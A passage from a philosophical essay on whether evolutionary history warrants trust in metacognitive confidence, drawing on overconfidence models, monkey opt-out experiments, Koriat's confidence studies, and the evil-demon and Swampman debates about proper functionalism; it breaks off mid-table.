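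On one view, selection probably favoured accurate beliefs, at least about everyday matters. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen, so it must do something useful enough to justify that. An animal that acts on a true belief generally succeeds, while one that acts on a false belief wastes its effort. Reasoning uses resources and some errors are unavoidable, so the best an animal can do is get as much relevant truth as its resources allow.

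Religious beliefs do worse by this standard, because none of the leading accounts of how they evolved mentions whether they are true. Scientific beliefs do better, though indirectly. Understanding quantum mechanics did not help our ancestors survive, but scientists can defend their methods with the ordinary faculties that did.

Boucher accepts most of this but denies that it answers the sceptic. A faculty can have truth as its function and still be highly unreliable if finding the truth would reduce fitness enough, as the rats' food aversions suggest. Graham's requirement of reliability excludes such faculties, but someone still has to show that a given faculty meets it.

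Papineau argues that people's ability to form accurate beliefs on many subjects began as a by-product of two other abilities, understanding other minds and working out means to ends. He adds that selection may well have encouraged it once it existed. If a monitor began in a similar way, accuracy would become its function only when selection started to preserve the monitor for being accurate.

Wilkins and Griffiths's approach suggests a test for metacognitive beliefs. When such a belief helped our ancestors, did it help because it was true?

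### When overestimating oneself pays

For beliefs about one's own strengths, the answer may often be no. Johnson and Fowler (2011), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, model two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it for free. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the more capable one takes the resource. An individual's expected payoff is

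p(win) × (r − c) − p(lose) × c + p(unclaimed) × r,

where the last probability is the chance of getting the resource because the rival doesn't claim it.

Each individual claims the resource if it thinks it is more capable than its rival. It overestimates the rival's capability by ε half the time and underestimates it by ε the other half. It perceives its own capability as the true value plus k, where k is positive for the overconfident, zero for the unbiased and negative for the underconfident. More successful strategies spread through the population by inheritance or imitation.

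An unbiased individual sometimes gives up a resource it would have won because it overestimates a slightly weaker rival. If k equals ε, overconfidence exactly cancels the worst overestimate of the rival, so the individual always claims the resource when it is stronger. The drawback is that when it underestimates a stronger rival, it sometimes picks a fight that it loses.

A simple comparison explains when the extra confidence is worth having. Suppose everyone has k = ε, and consider an individual who is slightly less confident. It avoids some losing fights and saves c each time, but it also gives up some near-even contests that it would have won. In those contests the weaker rival fights only half the time, so winning is worth r − c/2 on average. If the two situations are about equally common, the extra confidence is an advantage when r − c/2 > c, that is, when r/c > 3/2, which is the threshold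 Johnson and Fowler report. Confidence above ε never helps here, because it only adds fights with stronger rivals who always fight.

| Value of the resource relative to the cost of fighting | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| r/c above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident by ε |
| r/c between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of individuals overconfident and underconfident by ε; or everyone is unbiased, if ε is small enough |
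| r/c below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident by ε; or, with moderate uncertainty, a mixture of unbiased individuals and individuals underconfident by 2ε |

Johnson and Fowler also ran simulations in which errors about rivals are normally distributed. Selection favours overconfidence when r/c is above roughly 0.7 and underconfidence when it is below. Unbiased individuals are stable only exactly at the threshold. If conflict harms winners only a fifth as much as losers, the threshold falls to 0.45. The favoured bias, in either direction, grows with uncertainty about rivals.

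Overconfidence in the model doesn't work by bluffing, because nobody can see anyone else's k. This distinguishes the model from Robert Trivers's older proposal that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza object that Trivers's proposal doesn't explain why anyone believes sincere boasts when self-deception is so common. The objection doesn't apply to Johnson and Fowler's model, which doesn't require anyone to believe a boast.

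It is less clear that Johnson and Fowler's model explains a false *belief*. An individual with an accurate view of itself could follow the rule "claim unless the rival seems stronger by more than ε" and behave identically. Johnson and Fowler accept something close to this, saying that overconfident individuals act as if they were comparing expected outcomes with a required premium for risk. They suggest that selection might favour the bias because it is a simpler way to get the same result. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, find such proposals incomplete and insist on separating cognitive biases, which can be optimal, from outcome biases, which are suboptimal. The model shows that boldness in claiming things can be useful, but this would support a distorted self-image only if evolution couldn't easily produce the boldness without it.

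Johnson and Fowler's result is related to error management theory, which concerns judgements under uncertainty where one kind of mistake has long been more harmful than the other. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, say that biases in such cases may be design features rather than flaws. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) applies the theory to biases ranging from judgements of approaching objects to expectations about the future. But the philosopher Jefferson, who examines the theory as an explanation of unrealistic optimism, finds conceptual problems in matching it to the data and some evidence against it. So the fact that people are often overconfident is not yet good evidence that their overconfidence evolved for these reasons.

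In 2009, Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett reviewed whether selection has ever favoured false beliefs as such. According to Wilkins and Griffiths, they concluded that the most plausible example is people's unrealistically positive view of themselves and their prospects. Boucher thinks this example is especially hard to describe as a compromise in the pursuit of truth. If thinking well of yourself makes you happier and more persistent, it does so whether or not you are as good as you think.

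Wilkins and Griffiths maintain that biases like this could only have evolved in creatures already selected for tracking the truth. The overconfidence model fits their claim rather well. Its individuals perceive their own capability perfectly and then add the same constant, k, every time. They are badly calibrated, but they still feel stronger when they are stronger, so the model gives no reason to expect poor discrimination. The model also concerns capability in contests, and showing that people gain from overrating their memories would take a further argument.

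### When declining a test pays

Momentary doubt about a memory is more directly connected to truth, and opt-out experiments illustrate why. In a well-known experiment that Robert Hampton published in 2001, two rhesus monkeys each saw a picture on a screen, waited, and then had to pick it out from four pictures. On two-thirds of the trials, a monkey could decline this test, and on the rest it had to take it. A correct answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining earned an ordinary food pellet, which monkeys like less than peanuts.

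Both monkeys did better on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. When Hampton occasionally left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined the test more often.

The woman's 100 recollections show why the payoffs matter. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0 and declining to answer 0.6. She is right 80% of the time overall, 90% when she feels sure and 40% when she feels unsure.

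| Policy | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Take every test | 80 × 1 | 80 |
| Decline when unsure | 72 × 1 + 20 × 0.6 | 84 |
| Decline 20 tests at random | 64 × 1 + 20 × 0.6 | 76 |
| Decline every test | 100 × 0.6 | 60 |

If her doubt had no connection with error, relying on it would be no better than declining at random, which is worse than never declining. Relying on her actual doubt beats both taking every test and declining every test when the reward for declining is between 0.4 and 0.9. A process that rewarded creatures this way would therefore favour doubts that accompany mistakes.

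Natural situations can have the same structure. A forager who half remembers a fruit tree across the valley can walk there or settle for the poorer food nearby. She wastes an afternoon if she trusts a false memory and misses a better meal if she doubts a true one. Her doubt helps her because it is right often enough, so it passes the test Wilkins and Griffiths suggest.

Hampton's experiment is weaker evidence about evolution than about what monkeys can do. His monkeys learned in the laboratory when it was better to decline a memory test, so learning partly shaped their choices. They must already have had some internal difference between remembering and not remembering that could come to guide a choice, but that difference might be a by-product of how memory works.

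Kornell's doubts about monitoring in animals are harder to apply here, because Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take the test before they saw the four test pictures, so they couldn't have been responding to their own hesitation over them. They might still have used something they did while waiting, such as continuing to look towards where the picture had been. That would matter a great deal if we were asking whether monkeys are aware of their memories, but the selectionist argument requires only that some cue correlates with error and that the animal acts on the cue because of that correlation.

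### Doubting a memory and believing in one's memory

The case that selection favoured accuracy is therefore stronger for momentary doubts than for general beliefs about one's ability. A doubt about one recollection affects one choice, which usually goes better if the doubt is correct. A general belief affects many choices, including whether to compete and whether to keep trying, and being wrong can help with some of them. General beliefs surely vary, however, in how readily experience corrects them. Someone who overrates her swimming may find out the first time she crosses a deep river, while someone who overrates her judgement of character could go for years without a clear correction.

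Even for momentary doubt, the support is mainly for discrimination. Suppose the woman feels 99% confident when she is sure and 95% confident when she is unsure. If she declines whenever her confidence falls below 60%, she never declines and earns 80. If she declines whenever it falls below 97%, she earns 84, the same as someone with perfectly calibrated confidence. Selection can therefore correct her behaviour by moving the point at which she declines, without changing her inflated confidence.

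Inflated confidence could also make her overestimate how reliable her memory is in general. If she judged her memory by how confident she usually feels, she would conclude that she is right about 98% of the time, when she is right 80% of the time.

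## Why past success may not show present reliability

Even if selection kept the woman's monitor because it sorted her ancestors' true recollections from their false ones, that history does not settle whether she should trust her sureness about "Martin" now, in a modern street. If Graham is right, the history implies that her monitor is reliable whenever it functions normally in normal conditions. But conditions may have changed since then, her faculties may have decayed because selection stopped maintaining them, or her belief may concern a subject on which selection never tested them.

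### Changed conditions

Most differences between a modern street and an ancestral camp don't affect memory. The ones that matter affect whether the cues that make a person feel sure still go with the truth. Someone who feels sure of names that come to mind quickly is reliable only if those names are mostly right. In a small group where people heard each other's names every day, a name that came quickly with a face probably belonged to that face. But someone who watches television learns hundreds of faces with two names each, the actor's and the character's, and the wrong one may come first.

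Vlerick and Broadbent, in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, discuss people's tendency to ignore base rates, which may have suited earlier conditions better than ours. In Papineau's cancer puzzle, for example, people forget how few people have the disease. Natural environments rarely present anyone with a random sample, so ignoring base rates would have done little harm and saved effort that people could use to learn other things. But base rates matter in a modern clinic that screens thousands of people.

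Vlerick and Broadbent don't think that everything people believe has become doubtful in this way. They expect core beliefs of common sense, such as that other people have minds, to have survived the move to modern surroundings. So the fact that the world has changed isn't much of an objection until someone identifies a cue that no longer works. (The same is true of an AI system in use outside the conditions of its training.)

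### History against ten checks

The woman can put a number on her doubt. Let m be the probability that her conditions match those in which selection favoured her monitor, as far as the monitor's cues are concerned. Suppose her "sure" answers are right 90% of the time if the conditions match and 40% of the time if they don't. Before she has checked any names, the probability that a "sure" answer is right is

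0.9m + 0.4(1 − m) = 0.4 + 0.5m.

Suppose also that she would rather wave than risk getting more than one name in five wrong. She then needs 0.4 + 0.5m to be at least 0.8, so m must be at least 0.8. Evidence that her ancestors' monitors were accurate doesn't help show that m is that high, because m concerns how similar her surroundings are to theirs.

After reading a good deal about human evolution, she puts m at 0.90, which gives an expected accuracy of 85%. Then a friend takes ten names she felt sure of and looks them up in a staff directory. Only five are right. The probability of exactly five right answers out of ten is

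- 252 × 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0015 if the conditions match;
- 252 × 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.2007 if they don't.

(There are 252 ways to choose which five are right.) The result is about 135 times as probable without a match as with one. Her odds in favour of a match were 9 to 1, so they are now 9 to 135, or 1 to 15, and m has fallen to about 0.06. Other results would have changed m as follows:

| Right out of ten | New value of m | Expected accuracy of the next "sure" answer |
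|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 | 90% |
| 7 | 0.92 | 86% |
| 6 | 0.47 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 43% |

Each right answer multiplies the odds of a match by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each wrong answer divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so one wrong answer more than cancels two right ones. For m to still be 0.8 after she gets only five right, it would have to start at about 0.998. Few hypotheses about the ancient past deserve that much confidence. History matters most when she has no checks, and a few checks can outweigh it.

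The calculation is simplified because it allows only two success rates. Five right out of ten is equally probable at rates of 60% and 40%, so the check is strong evidence against 90% but doesn't show which lower rate is correct. The calculation also treats the ten names as independent. If she had learned them all at the same loud party, the noise could explain all five mistakes.

The friend's directory is important too. Vlerick and Broadbent borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who asks how we might test a thermometer. Checking it against its own earlier readings would hardly ever reveal a mistake, but checking it against other thermometers could. If the woman had checked the ten names by trying to recall them again, she would have been testing her memory against itself.

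### When selection stops maintaining a faculty

A faculty can also fail in conditions that suit it if selection no longer maintains it. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and they stay rare only as long as their carriers leave fewer descendants. Fish whose ancestors have lived in dark caves for many generations often have reduced eyes or none. If people's survival stopped depending on whether they doubted the right memories, perhaps because they could consult written records, their monitors might deteriorate in the same way. There has been little time for this, however, because writing is only about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations, and for most of that period most people couldn't read.

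In 1994, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a "modern history" theory of functions, which takes such changes into account. On this theory, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has maintained the trait *recently*, whatever explains how it first spread. The human appendix is a standard example. If it helped our distant ancestors digest tough plants but hasn't helped anyone do so recently, digesting plants is no longer its function. On a theory that counted the appendix's whole history, digesting plants could still be its function, though it fails to perform it.

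Whether the woman's sureness has warrant could depend on which theory of function we choose. Suppose selection first favoured human monitors because they were accurate, but for the last 100,000 years has maintained them only because confident people win arguments. If the original selection is enough to give a monitor its function, hers still has the function of sorting true recollections from false ones. On Godfrey-Smith's theory, it has lost that function, so a selectionist can't appeal to its early successes to warrant her sureness now.

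A modern-history function is better evidence of present reliability than an ancient one, because there has been less time for things to go wrong. But it is harder to establish. A selectionist would have to show that accuracy still affected which monitors persisted after people had settled in villages, divided their labour and begun to write. Learning may supply a more recent history. So may the theory of functions that Graham now prefers, on which a trait's function depends on how its earlier stages helped to maintain the same organism, so the relevant successes might be as recent as last month.

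Even if the woman's monitor succeeded last month, a stroke last night could have stopped it from working as it did when it acquired its function. On Graham's account, such damage matters more than a change in her surroundings. Her verdicts have no warrant of any grade if the monitor has broken down, but they can still have the lowest grade if only her surroundings have changed, because that grade requires normal functioning but not normal conditions. She may be unable to feel the difference, and the friend's ten checks don't reveal it either, since a sound monitor on a misleading street could do as badly as a damaged one on an ordinary street.

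### Beliefs outside the original domain

Even if nothing had changed since the Stone Age and everyone's faculties worked perfectly, some beliefs would gain no support from the history of selection. Vlerick and Broadbent illustrate this with folk physics, the everyday and partly innate understanding of how objects move. It helps people judge where a thrown stone will land or what will happen when objects collide. But it also leads them to think that rest is the natural state of things and that a moving object has something like an inner push that keeps it going. According to Newton, an object keeps moving at the same speed in a straight line unless some force acts on it. People rarely see this because friction slows almost everything they push.

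Folk physics was therefore wrong about motion in ancestral conditions too, though the error rarely caused problems. The same is true of folk biology, in which people assume that all members of a species share a hidden essence. This assumption helps them guess whether an unfamiliar plant is safe to eat, but it conflicts with evolutionary theory, in which a species is a varied population that changes over time.

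Vlerick and Broadbent reject the optimistic inference that, because our faculties find the truth about everyday matters, they will also find it in science and we should trust them there. They object to moving from one domain to another without showing that the two are closely connected. They accept the replies to scepticism that Wilkins and Griffiths and others have given, but refuting the claim that *all* our faculties are unreliable does not show that any particular one is reliable on any particular subject. They also doubt that science is an extension of common sense, since scientists so often have to override common sense. They would rather test our faculties in each domain separately.

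The monitor also has to be assessed separately for each kind of judgement. The woman's ancestors presumably had to remember who was who, so selection may have acted on something close to her sureness about a colleague's name. It is much less clear that selection acted on anyone's sureness about a proof, a diagnosis or a share price. She might be right 90% of the time when she feels sure about people she knows and 40% of the time when she feels sure about probabilities. If she concludes that she is generally reliable when she feels sure, no single figure for that reliability will be accurate for both.

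The selectionist can reply that the monitor has the broader function of assessing whatever its owner is thinking about. Vlerick and Broadbent mention that humans evolved in a remarkably unstable environment, which may have favoured an ability to find out the truth in many different settings. That would support the broader function if monitoring was part of this ability and was accurate across those settings. But a record of success with plants and people doesn't by itself establish the broader function, because a monitor that is accurate about those subjects may be inaccurate about others.

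### Questions that mislead almost everyone

Nobody can test a modern monitor in the Stone Age for comparison, but psychologists can produce a small mismatch by asking misleading questions. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, Koriat (2008) gave 41 psychology students 105 general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. He deliberately included many that he expected people to get wrong. The students answered each question and rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

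Koriat then sorted the questions by how the students had answered them. A question had a clear majority if at least 28 of the 41 students chose the same answer.

| Type of question | Number | Answers that were right | Average confidence | Correlation between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear majority for the right answer | 35 | 80.6% | 77.8% | +0.47 |
| No clear majority | 57 | 52.6% | 65.0% | +0.04 |
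| Clear majority for the wrong answer | 13 | 22.9% | 69.2% | −0.24 |

(Koriat's article gives the first row's 80.6% and 77.8% in the opposite order, but he describes the students as slightly *under*confident there, and his overall averages fit only the order in the table.)

The correlation is positive if a student tends to be right more often when she is more confident. On the misleading questions it was negative, so higher confidence was a sign of error. Koriat could compare average confidence in right and wrong answers to these questions for 39 students, and 29 of them were more confident in their wrong answers. The pattern was similar even in the better-informed half of the group.

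The reversal was fairly weak. Koriat matched the misleading questions with ordinary ones on which the majority was equally large. The students were 15.8 percentage points more confident in the popular answer than in the unpopular one on the ordinary questions, but only 4.8 points more confident on the misleading ones. Koriat sorted the questions by the students' own answers, which guarantees low accuracy in the last row but doesn't guarantee higher confidence in the wrong answers.

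*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) brings together 16 experiments, including five in which the researchers had picked out the deceptive items in advance. In one of these, people read sentences like "The hungry python caught the mouse" and later had to say whether they had seen "The hungry python ate the mouse". Other experiments were about the lengths of lines, the positions of cities and the preferences of other people. In all 16, confidence was associated with accuracy on ordinary items and with error on deceptive ones.

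Misleading questions are hard to find, which should give a selectionist some comfort. Koriat cites an experiment by Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues in which people got only 53% of informally chosen questions right, but 72% when the researchers drew the questions at random from a natural class, such as comparisons between the populations of two cities. Their overconfidence also disappeared. Koriat thinks that evolution and learning have fitted people's confidence to the world they live in. His experiments support the view that a history of success can produce a useful monitor, but they also show that the monitor can become worse than useless when the questions change, and the students gave no sign of noticing when it did.

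### Why the monitor fails along with the memory

A monitor that relies on the same evidence as the memory it assesses is likely to fail when that memory fails, which is when the monitor is needed most.

An earlier experiment of Koriat's shows how this can happen. He asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages they didn't know with their English equivalents, such as guessing which of "tuun" and "luk" means "deep" and which means "shallow". They were right 58% of the time overall, a little better than chance, but 54% of the time when least confident and 66% when most confident. Koriat's explanation is that certain sounds suggest certain meanings, and whatever made an answer attractive also made it feel right, even though people couldn't tell directly whether it was. When he added many pairs for which people tend to choose the wrong meaning, they became more confident in their wrong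 guesses.

He has since developed this idea into a model. In it, someone who faces a question with two possible answers thinks of several considerations, chooses the answer that most of them favour, and is more confident the more consistently they favour it. In a simple version, there are five independent considerations, each with a 70% chance of favouring the right answer on an ordinary question but only a 30% chance on a misleading one.

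| Considerations that favour the chosen answer | Chance it is right: ordinary question | Chance it is right: misleading question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 93% | 7% |
| 3 of 5 | 70% | 30% |

The person follows the same rule in both cases, and complete agreement among her considerations feels the same to her. Real considerations aren't independent, which may be one reason the actual reversal is much weaker than this. Speed shows a similar pattern, as Koriat's students chose faster when they were right on ordinary questions but faster when they were wrong on misleading ones, and they were more confident in quick answers on both. Thinking again wouldn't have helped them much, because people tend to choose the same popular answers when they see the questions a second time.

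This limits Michaelian's conclusion that even a poor monitor can improve the beliefs that pass through it. His formula gives that result only if the monitor accepts true recollections more readily than false ones. Suppose the woman recalls 100 names in misleading conditions, and 50 are right. She feels sure of 60, of which 24 are right, and unsure of 40, of which 26 are right. Her "sure" answers are right 40% of the time and her "unsure" answers 65%, so she would be right more often if she believed the names she doubts instead of the ones she feels sure of.

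But her "sure" answers could also fall to about 40% correct without any such reversal, if her monitor still accepted 90% of true names and 40% of false ones but only 23% of her recollections were true. Her sureness would still be informative, because the names she doubted would be right even less often. To find out which has happened, her friend would also have to look up some of the names she felt unsure of.

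A monitor is less likely to fail at the same time as the process it checks if it uses different evidence. If the woman can remember the meeting at which the man introduced himself, she has a reason to trust "Martin" besides how easily the name comes to mind. That memory could also be wrong, but it needn't be wrong for the same reason.

### Warrant in a vat

The selectionist can accept all of these objections and still hold that the woman's sureness is warranted. The objections concern whether her monitor is reliable where she is now, but the lowest of Graham's grades of warrant requires only that her monitor work as it did when it was reliable.

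In the early 1980s, Stewart Cohen set out the best-known argument for keeping warrant and present reliability apart, which is the argument behind the case of the deceived twin. In *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*, Graham calls the twin Vicki and puts her in a vat, where a computer gives her the experiences of someone walking around a park. Cohen's problem is "new" because it targets simple reliabilism, whereas Descartes used an evil demon to raise doubts about whether people know anything.

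Some reliabilists, including Thomas Senor and Jack Lyons, deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. They usually grant that her beliefs are rational, but suspect that people confuse rationality with justification. If justification is supposed to be a good route to truth, Vicki doesn't have it, because she has no chance of reaching the truth by trusting her senses.

Others have proposed different environments in which Vicki's senses must be reliable for her beliefs to be justified. Goldman once suggested the actual world, where vision works well. But Cohen imagined aliens who are clairvoyant because their world contains clairvoyance waves. Their beliefs seem justified, though clairvoyance doesn't work in our world. Burge suggests the conditions that shaped the perceiver's senses, which gives plausible results for both Vicki and the aliens.

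That still doesn't explain why reliability in those conditions should count in a vat. Graham (2019), in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?*, credits Burge with facing this question but finds his answer inadequate. Burge argues that warrant requires non-accidental reliability, and that only reliability in normal conditions is non-accidental. Someone could accept this and still think that warrant disappears when normal conditions do. Adding that Vicki's senses *would* be reliable in normal conditions doesn't help. In his later paper, Graham compares this to carrying Scottish banknotes in New Jersey, where they are worthless in a café even though they would buy coffee in Glasgow.

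Graham answers that Vicki's senses still meet a standard connected with truth, because they work in the way that once led to true beliefs. He considers this a real achievement, and more than being rational. He agrees with Senor and Lyons that Vicki has none of the higher grades of warrant in the vat. He also rejects the internalist view that experiences like Vicki's would justify her beliefs whatever their history. He thinks human senses wouldn't give anyone warrant anywhere if they had never been reliable in any conditions.

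Graham could put his view in terms of the banknotes. A Scottish note, unlike a forgery, is still genuine in New Jersey. An inspector might care about this difference, but someone who wants coffee needs to know what the note will buy. Likewise, the lowest grade of warrant distinguishes a sound faculty in bad surroundings from one that was never any good. This distinction is useful for assessing believers, but it doesn't guide a believer to the truth if she doesn't know what her surroundings are like. The selectionist can therefore keep the claim that the woman's sureness has warrant only by giving up the suggestion that this warrant indicates how likely she is to be right.

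The woman is also in a better position than Vicki, who can't run a check that the computer doesn't control. Once her friend reports that five of the ten names were wrong, the woman has a defeater for her confidence about other names. If she stays just as confident, her beliefs lose even the lowest grade of warrant, at least if warrant requires that the believer have no undefeated reason for doubt. Vicki's beliefs keep that grade only because she never learns of her errors.

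### Hume's problem

These objections are separate from David Hume's problem of induction, which is the problem of how to justify any inference from what we have observed to what we haven't. If they rested on that problem, the friend's checks would be no better than evolutionary history, because the checks are also in the past by the time the woman relies on them.

But the objections from changed conditions, decay and domain themselves depend on induction, because they use observations of misleading questions, cave fish and folk physics to suggest that something similar might be true of the woman's monitor. Lipton points out that calling a method reliable is a claim about the physical world, namely that the method's results correlate with the facts. If people can learn from experience that metals expand when heated, they can also learn from experience whether a thermometer works. Vlerick and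 Broadbent think the same holds for our own faculties, provided that the faculties could fail the test. So the woman can test her monitor by asking her friend to look up another ten names, without first answering Hume's objection to induction.

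## Reliable faculties with no history

If checking ten more names can show the woman whether her monitor works now, why does the monitor need a history? In the best-known test case, from 1987, Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp beside a dead tree when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys him and, by accident, rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact duplicate of him. This Swampman walks away, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers, though he has no ancestors and nobody designed him.

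In 1993, Ernest Sosa used the Swampman case against proper functionalism. Boyce and Moon's *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* quotes his view that Swampman could have warranted beliefs "not long after creation if not right away". Graham mentions a variant, also Sosa's, in which a hunter finds a Swampbaby, who grows up and learns all sorts of things. This variant is harder to dismiss because most of the adult's beliefs come from an ordinary education.

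Suppose lightning makes a duplicate of the woman. That evening the duplicate meets a roomful of strangers at a dinner, and an hour later she tries to recall their names. Her brain works exactly as the woman's does, so she is right 90% of the time when she feels sure and 40% of the time when she feels unsure. If asked how confident she is, she gives those same figures, so she is perfectly calibrated from the start. If the woman's sureness would have warrant at that dinner, it seems unfair to deny it to the duplicate's. The case therefore seems to show that present reliability is enough for warrant, as simple reliabilism holds.

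### Does the duplicate have beliefs?

One reply is that the duplicate has no beliefs yet, and so none that could have warrant. Graham calls this the consensus in the philosophy of mind and counts Millikan and Davidson among its supporters. He thinks having a mind requires a non-accidental relation between a thinker and what she thinks about. For a teleosemanticist, the duplicate's sureness can't mean "this is right", because she has no history in which acting on it helped anyone. But then her sureness is neither true nor false, and we can't call her calibrated.

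This removes the objection's main premise, but it is hard to believe of someone who can hold a normal conversation. Millikan, Neander and Papineau reply that their theory is only about real creatures. Papineau compares the theory to chemistry, where imagining a different liquid in the rivers doesn't show that water isn't H₂O.

Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that real creatures raise the same problem. Suppose a random mutation gives an animal a new inner state that occurs when snakes are near and makes it flee. Its offspring inherit the state and behave the same way. According to teleosemantics, the state represents snakes in the offspring but not in the parent, because it has a history of selection only in the offspring. Peters points out that every kind of representation must have first appeared in a creature like this parent. A teleosemanticist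 can therefore no longer dismiss such cases as imaginary, but she can accept the result. The first green beetle's colour likewise hid the beetle before it had the function of doing so.

A further difficulty for warrant is that a monitor can have the function of giving true verdicts only if it gave some true verdicts in the past. If the duplicate's earliest states have no content, none of them is true, so her record of true verdicts can't begin until she has acquired beliefs. Graham says that anyone who has existed long enough to have beliefs has existed long enough for her cognitive capacities to have functions. That may be roughly right in practice, but his theory seems to leave a short interval in which the duplicate has beliefs but her monitor has no function yet.

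Graham also argues that even if the duplicate has beliefs, she isn't the woman's epistemic equal at creation. She seems to remember a childhood she never had. She has never spoken to the people who taught the woman geography, and she has never worked through the reasoning behind the woman's opinions. Even a belief about a ball in front of her has no warrant at the first instant, because light from the ball hasn't yet reached her eyes. The argument works well against the duplicate's general belief that she is good with names, because the woman formed that belief over years of experience and the duplicate starts out with it. But it doesn't apply to the names the duplicate learns at dinner. Graham accepts that the dispute comes down to the period after creation and before any feedback, and he thinks intuitions about that period are "wobbly".

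### How little history a function needs

The next reply is that the duplicate's faculties will soon acquire functions. On Graham's general account, a trait's function is an effect that benefits the system the trait belongs to and, by doing so, causes the trait to persist or recur. Natural selection is only one way for this to happen. Even natural selection needn't be slow, because it maintains useful traits in every generation. But this *maintenance selection* requires a population, and there is only one duplicate.

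A faster mechanism, which Graham takes from Peter McLaughlin, operates within the duplicate's body. A heart keeps the body alive by pumping blood, and the living body replaces the heart's cells, so the heart exists next month partly because it pumps blood this month. Unlike natural selection, this process doesn't require reproduction. Mules are sterile, but their organs still keep them alive. The duplicate's heart has no function when it first beats, but acquires one as this cycle continues.

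Habits can have functions, as organs do, and can get them through trial-and-error learning. Graham holds that when a child learns to tie his shoes by trial and error, the function of the resulting skill is to tie shoes. Ordinary people's skills also get functions from the capacity to learn, which natural selection preserved because it helped their ancestors adapt. The duplicate's capacity to learn has no such history, so her habits can get functions only from their own successes.

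Garson's theory also allows functions to arise within one lifetime, because it counts differential retention in a population as well as reproduction. According to Graham, Garson's main argument is that we have no good reason to exclude retention, since it supports the same distinctions as reproduction, such as function versus side effect and working versus malfunctioning. Suppose the duplicate at first trusts both names that come to her quickly and names that seem to suit the face. People correct her, and she stops trusting the names that suit the face. Her trust in quick names lasted because it was more accurate, so accuracy could now be its function.

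But if she had trusted only quick names from the start, that habit would have had no competing habit to outlast. On Garson's theory, her monitor would then get no function from this source, however often she was right. It is odd that she would be better off starting with a bad habit and losing it.

The organisational theory, which Graham now prefers, avoids this result because it doesn't involve selection. It says that a trait T of a system S has the function F if and only if:

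1. S is a self-organising system with differentiated parts;
2. T did F in S;
3. by doing F in the past, T helped S to maintain itself;
4. T persists in S now at least partly because of this.

The theory requires no rivals. (As stated, it could also apply to parts of an android or a society.)

The third and fourth conditions are easy to meet for a monitor that stops the duplicate from eating a mushroom she only half remembers. They are harder to meet when the monitor checks her memory for names, because getting a name wrong at dinner would embarrass her but not kill her, and her monitor would probably persist anyway. A defender could say that the monitor gets its function from the uses that keep her alive, and keeps that function when it is applied to names. But the defender would then need to show that a single monitor with a single function covers both mushrooms and names.

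### Explaining the intuition away

Perhaps we should instead distrust the intuition that Swampman's beliefs are warranted. Bergmann suggested that people find these beliefs justified only insofar as they think of Swampman's faculties as working properly. Boyce and Moon, who are also proper functionalists, disagree. They ask us to keep firmly in mind that none of his organs has a function and then to picture him in conversation, where he still seems to know things.

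Boyce and Moon trace the intuition to a general principle: if one creature's belief is warranted, so is the same belief in any other creature that forms it in the same way and in a relevantly similar environment. They use research on infants to build a counterexample. Infants as young as four months can predict where a moving object will reappear after it passes behind something, and by nine months they reliably search for missing objects. Boyce and Moon conclude that infants know hidden objects still exist, though nobody taught them.

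In a thought experiment, Billy is a human infant with a birth defect that makes him believe that red balls cease to exist when they roll out of sight. Zork is an alien infant, physically almost indistinguishable from a human, whose planet has red spheres that really do vanish when anyone stops watching them, and his species naturally believes that they do. If both infants watch a red sphere go behind a screen on Zork's planet, they form the same true belief through the same physical process. Yet Zork seems to know that the sphere is gone, while Billy seems to be right by accident. If so, the principle is false, and the Swampman case loses its support.

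The psychology makes it plausible that infants have unlearned knowledge, but the argument still depends on an intuition about Billy. Jeff Tolly objected to an earlier step, in which Billy is on Earth and scientists secretly destroy each red ball with a laser once he can't see it. If they intend to do this for the rest of his life, his way of forming the belief is reliable, and it is less obvious that he lacks warrant. In *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism*, Boyce and Moon admit that this version is more persuasive but still think he is right only by coincidence.

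A critic could also repair the principle by adding that the second creature must not be malfunctioning. Billy has a defect, so he would no longer be a counterexample. The duplicate has no functions, so nothing in her can malfunction, and the principle would still apply to her. The repaired principle would not cover some critics' cases, in which a malfunction makes a creature more reliable, but Swampman is the hardest of the critics' cases for proper functionalists.

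Boyce and Plantinga suggest that Swampman is reliable merely by accident, so even his true beliefs fall short of knowledge. Boyce and Moon support a similar conclusion with an example. Gloria's sister spins the hands of a working clock as a prank, and by luck they stop at the correct time. Gloria looks at the clock just afterwards and correctly believes that it is almost noon, but it seems that she doesn't know this. If she looks three hours later instead, the clock is still right and could not easily be wrong by then, but it would be strange if waiting had given her knowledge. Boyce and Moon likewise deny that Swampman knows anything, either at creation or hours later.

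The comparison is persuasive about knowledge, which is what they mean by "warrant", but less so about warrant in the modest sense. Gloria has used the clock every day and has good reason to trust it, so her belief seems justified even though she doesn't know the time. The duplicate's confidence could be similarly justified.

### A month of corrections

On Monday evening, the duplicate gives her first "sure" verdicts, and nobody has yet told her whether they are right. On Tuesday she greets ten people whose names she feels sure of. Nine smile and one corrects her. By the end of the month she has had several hundred such reactions, and she has avoided a few mushrooms. The theories disagree about when her monitor acquires the function of giving true verdicts:

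| Source of the function | When her monitor acquires it |
|---|---|
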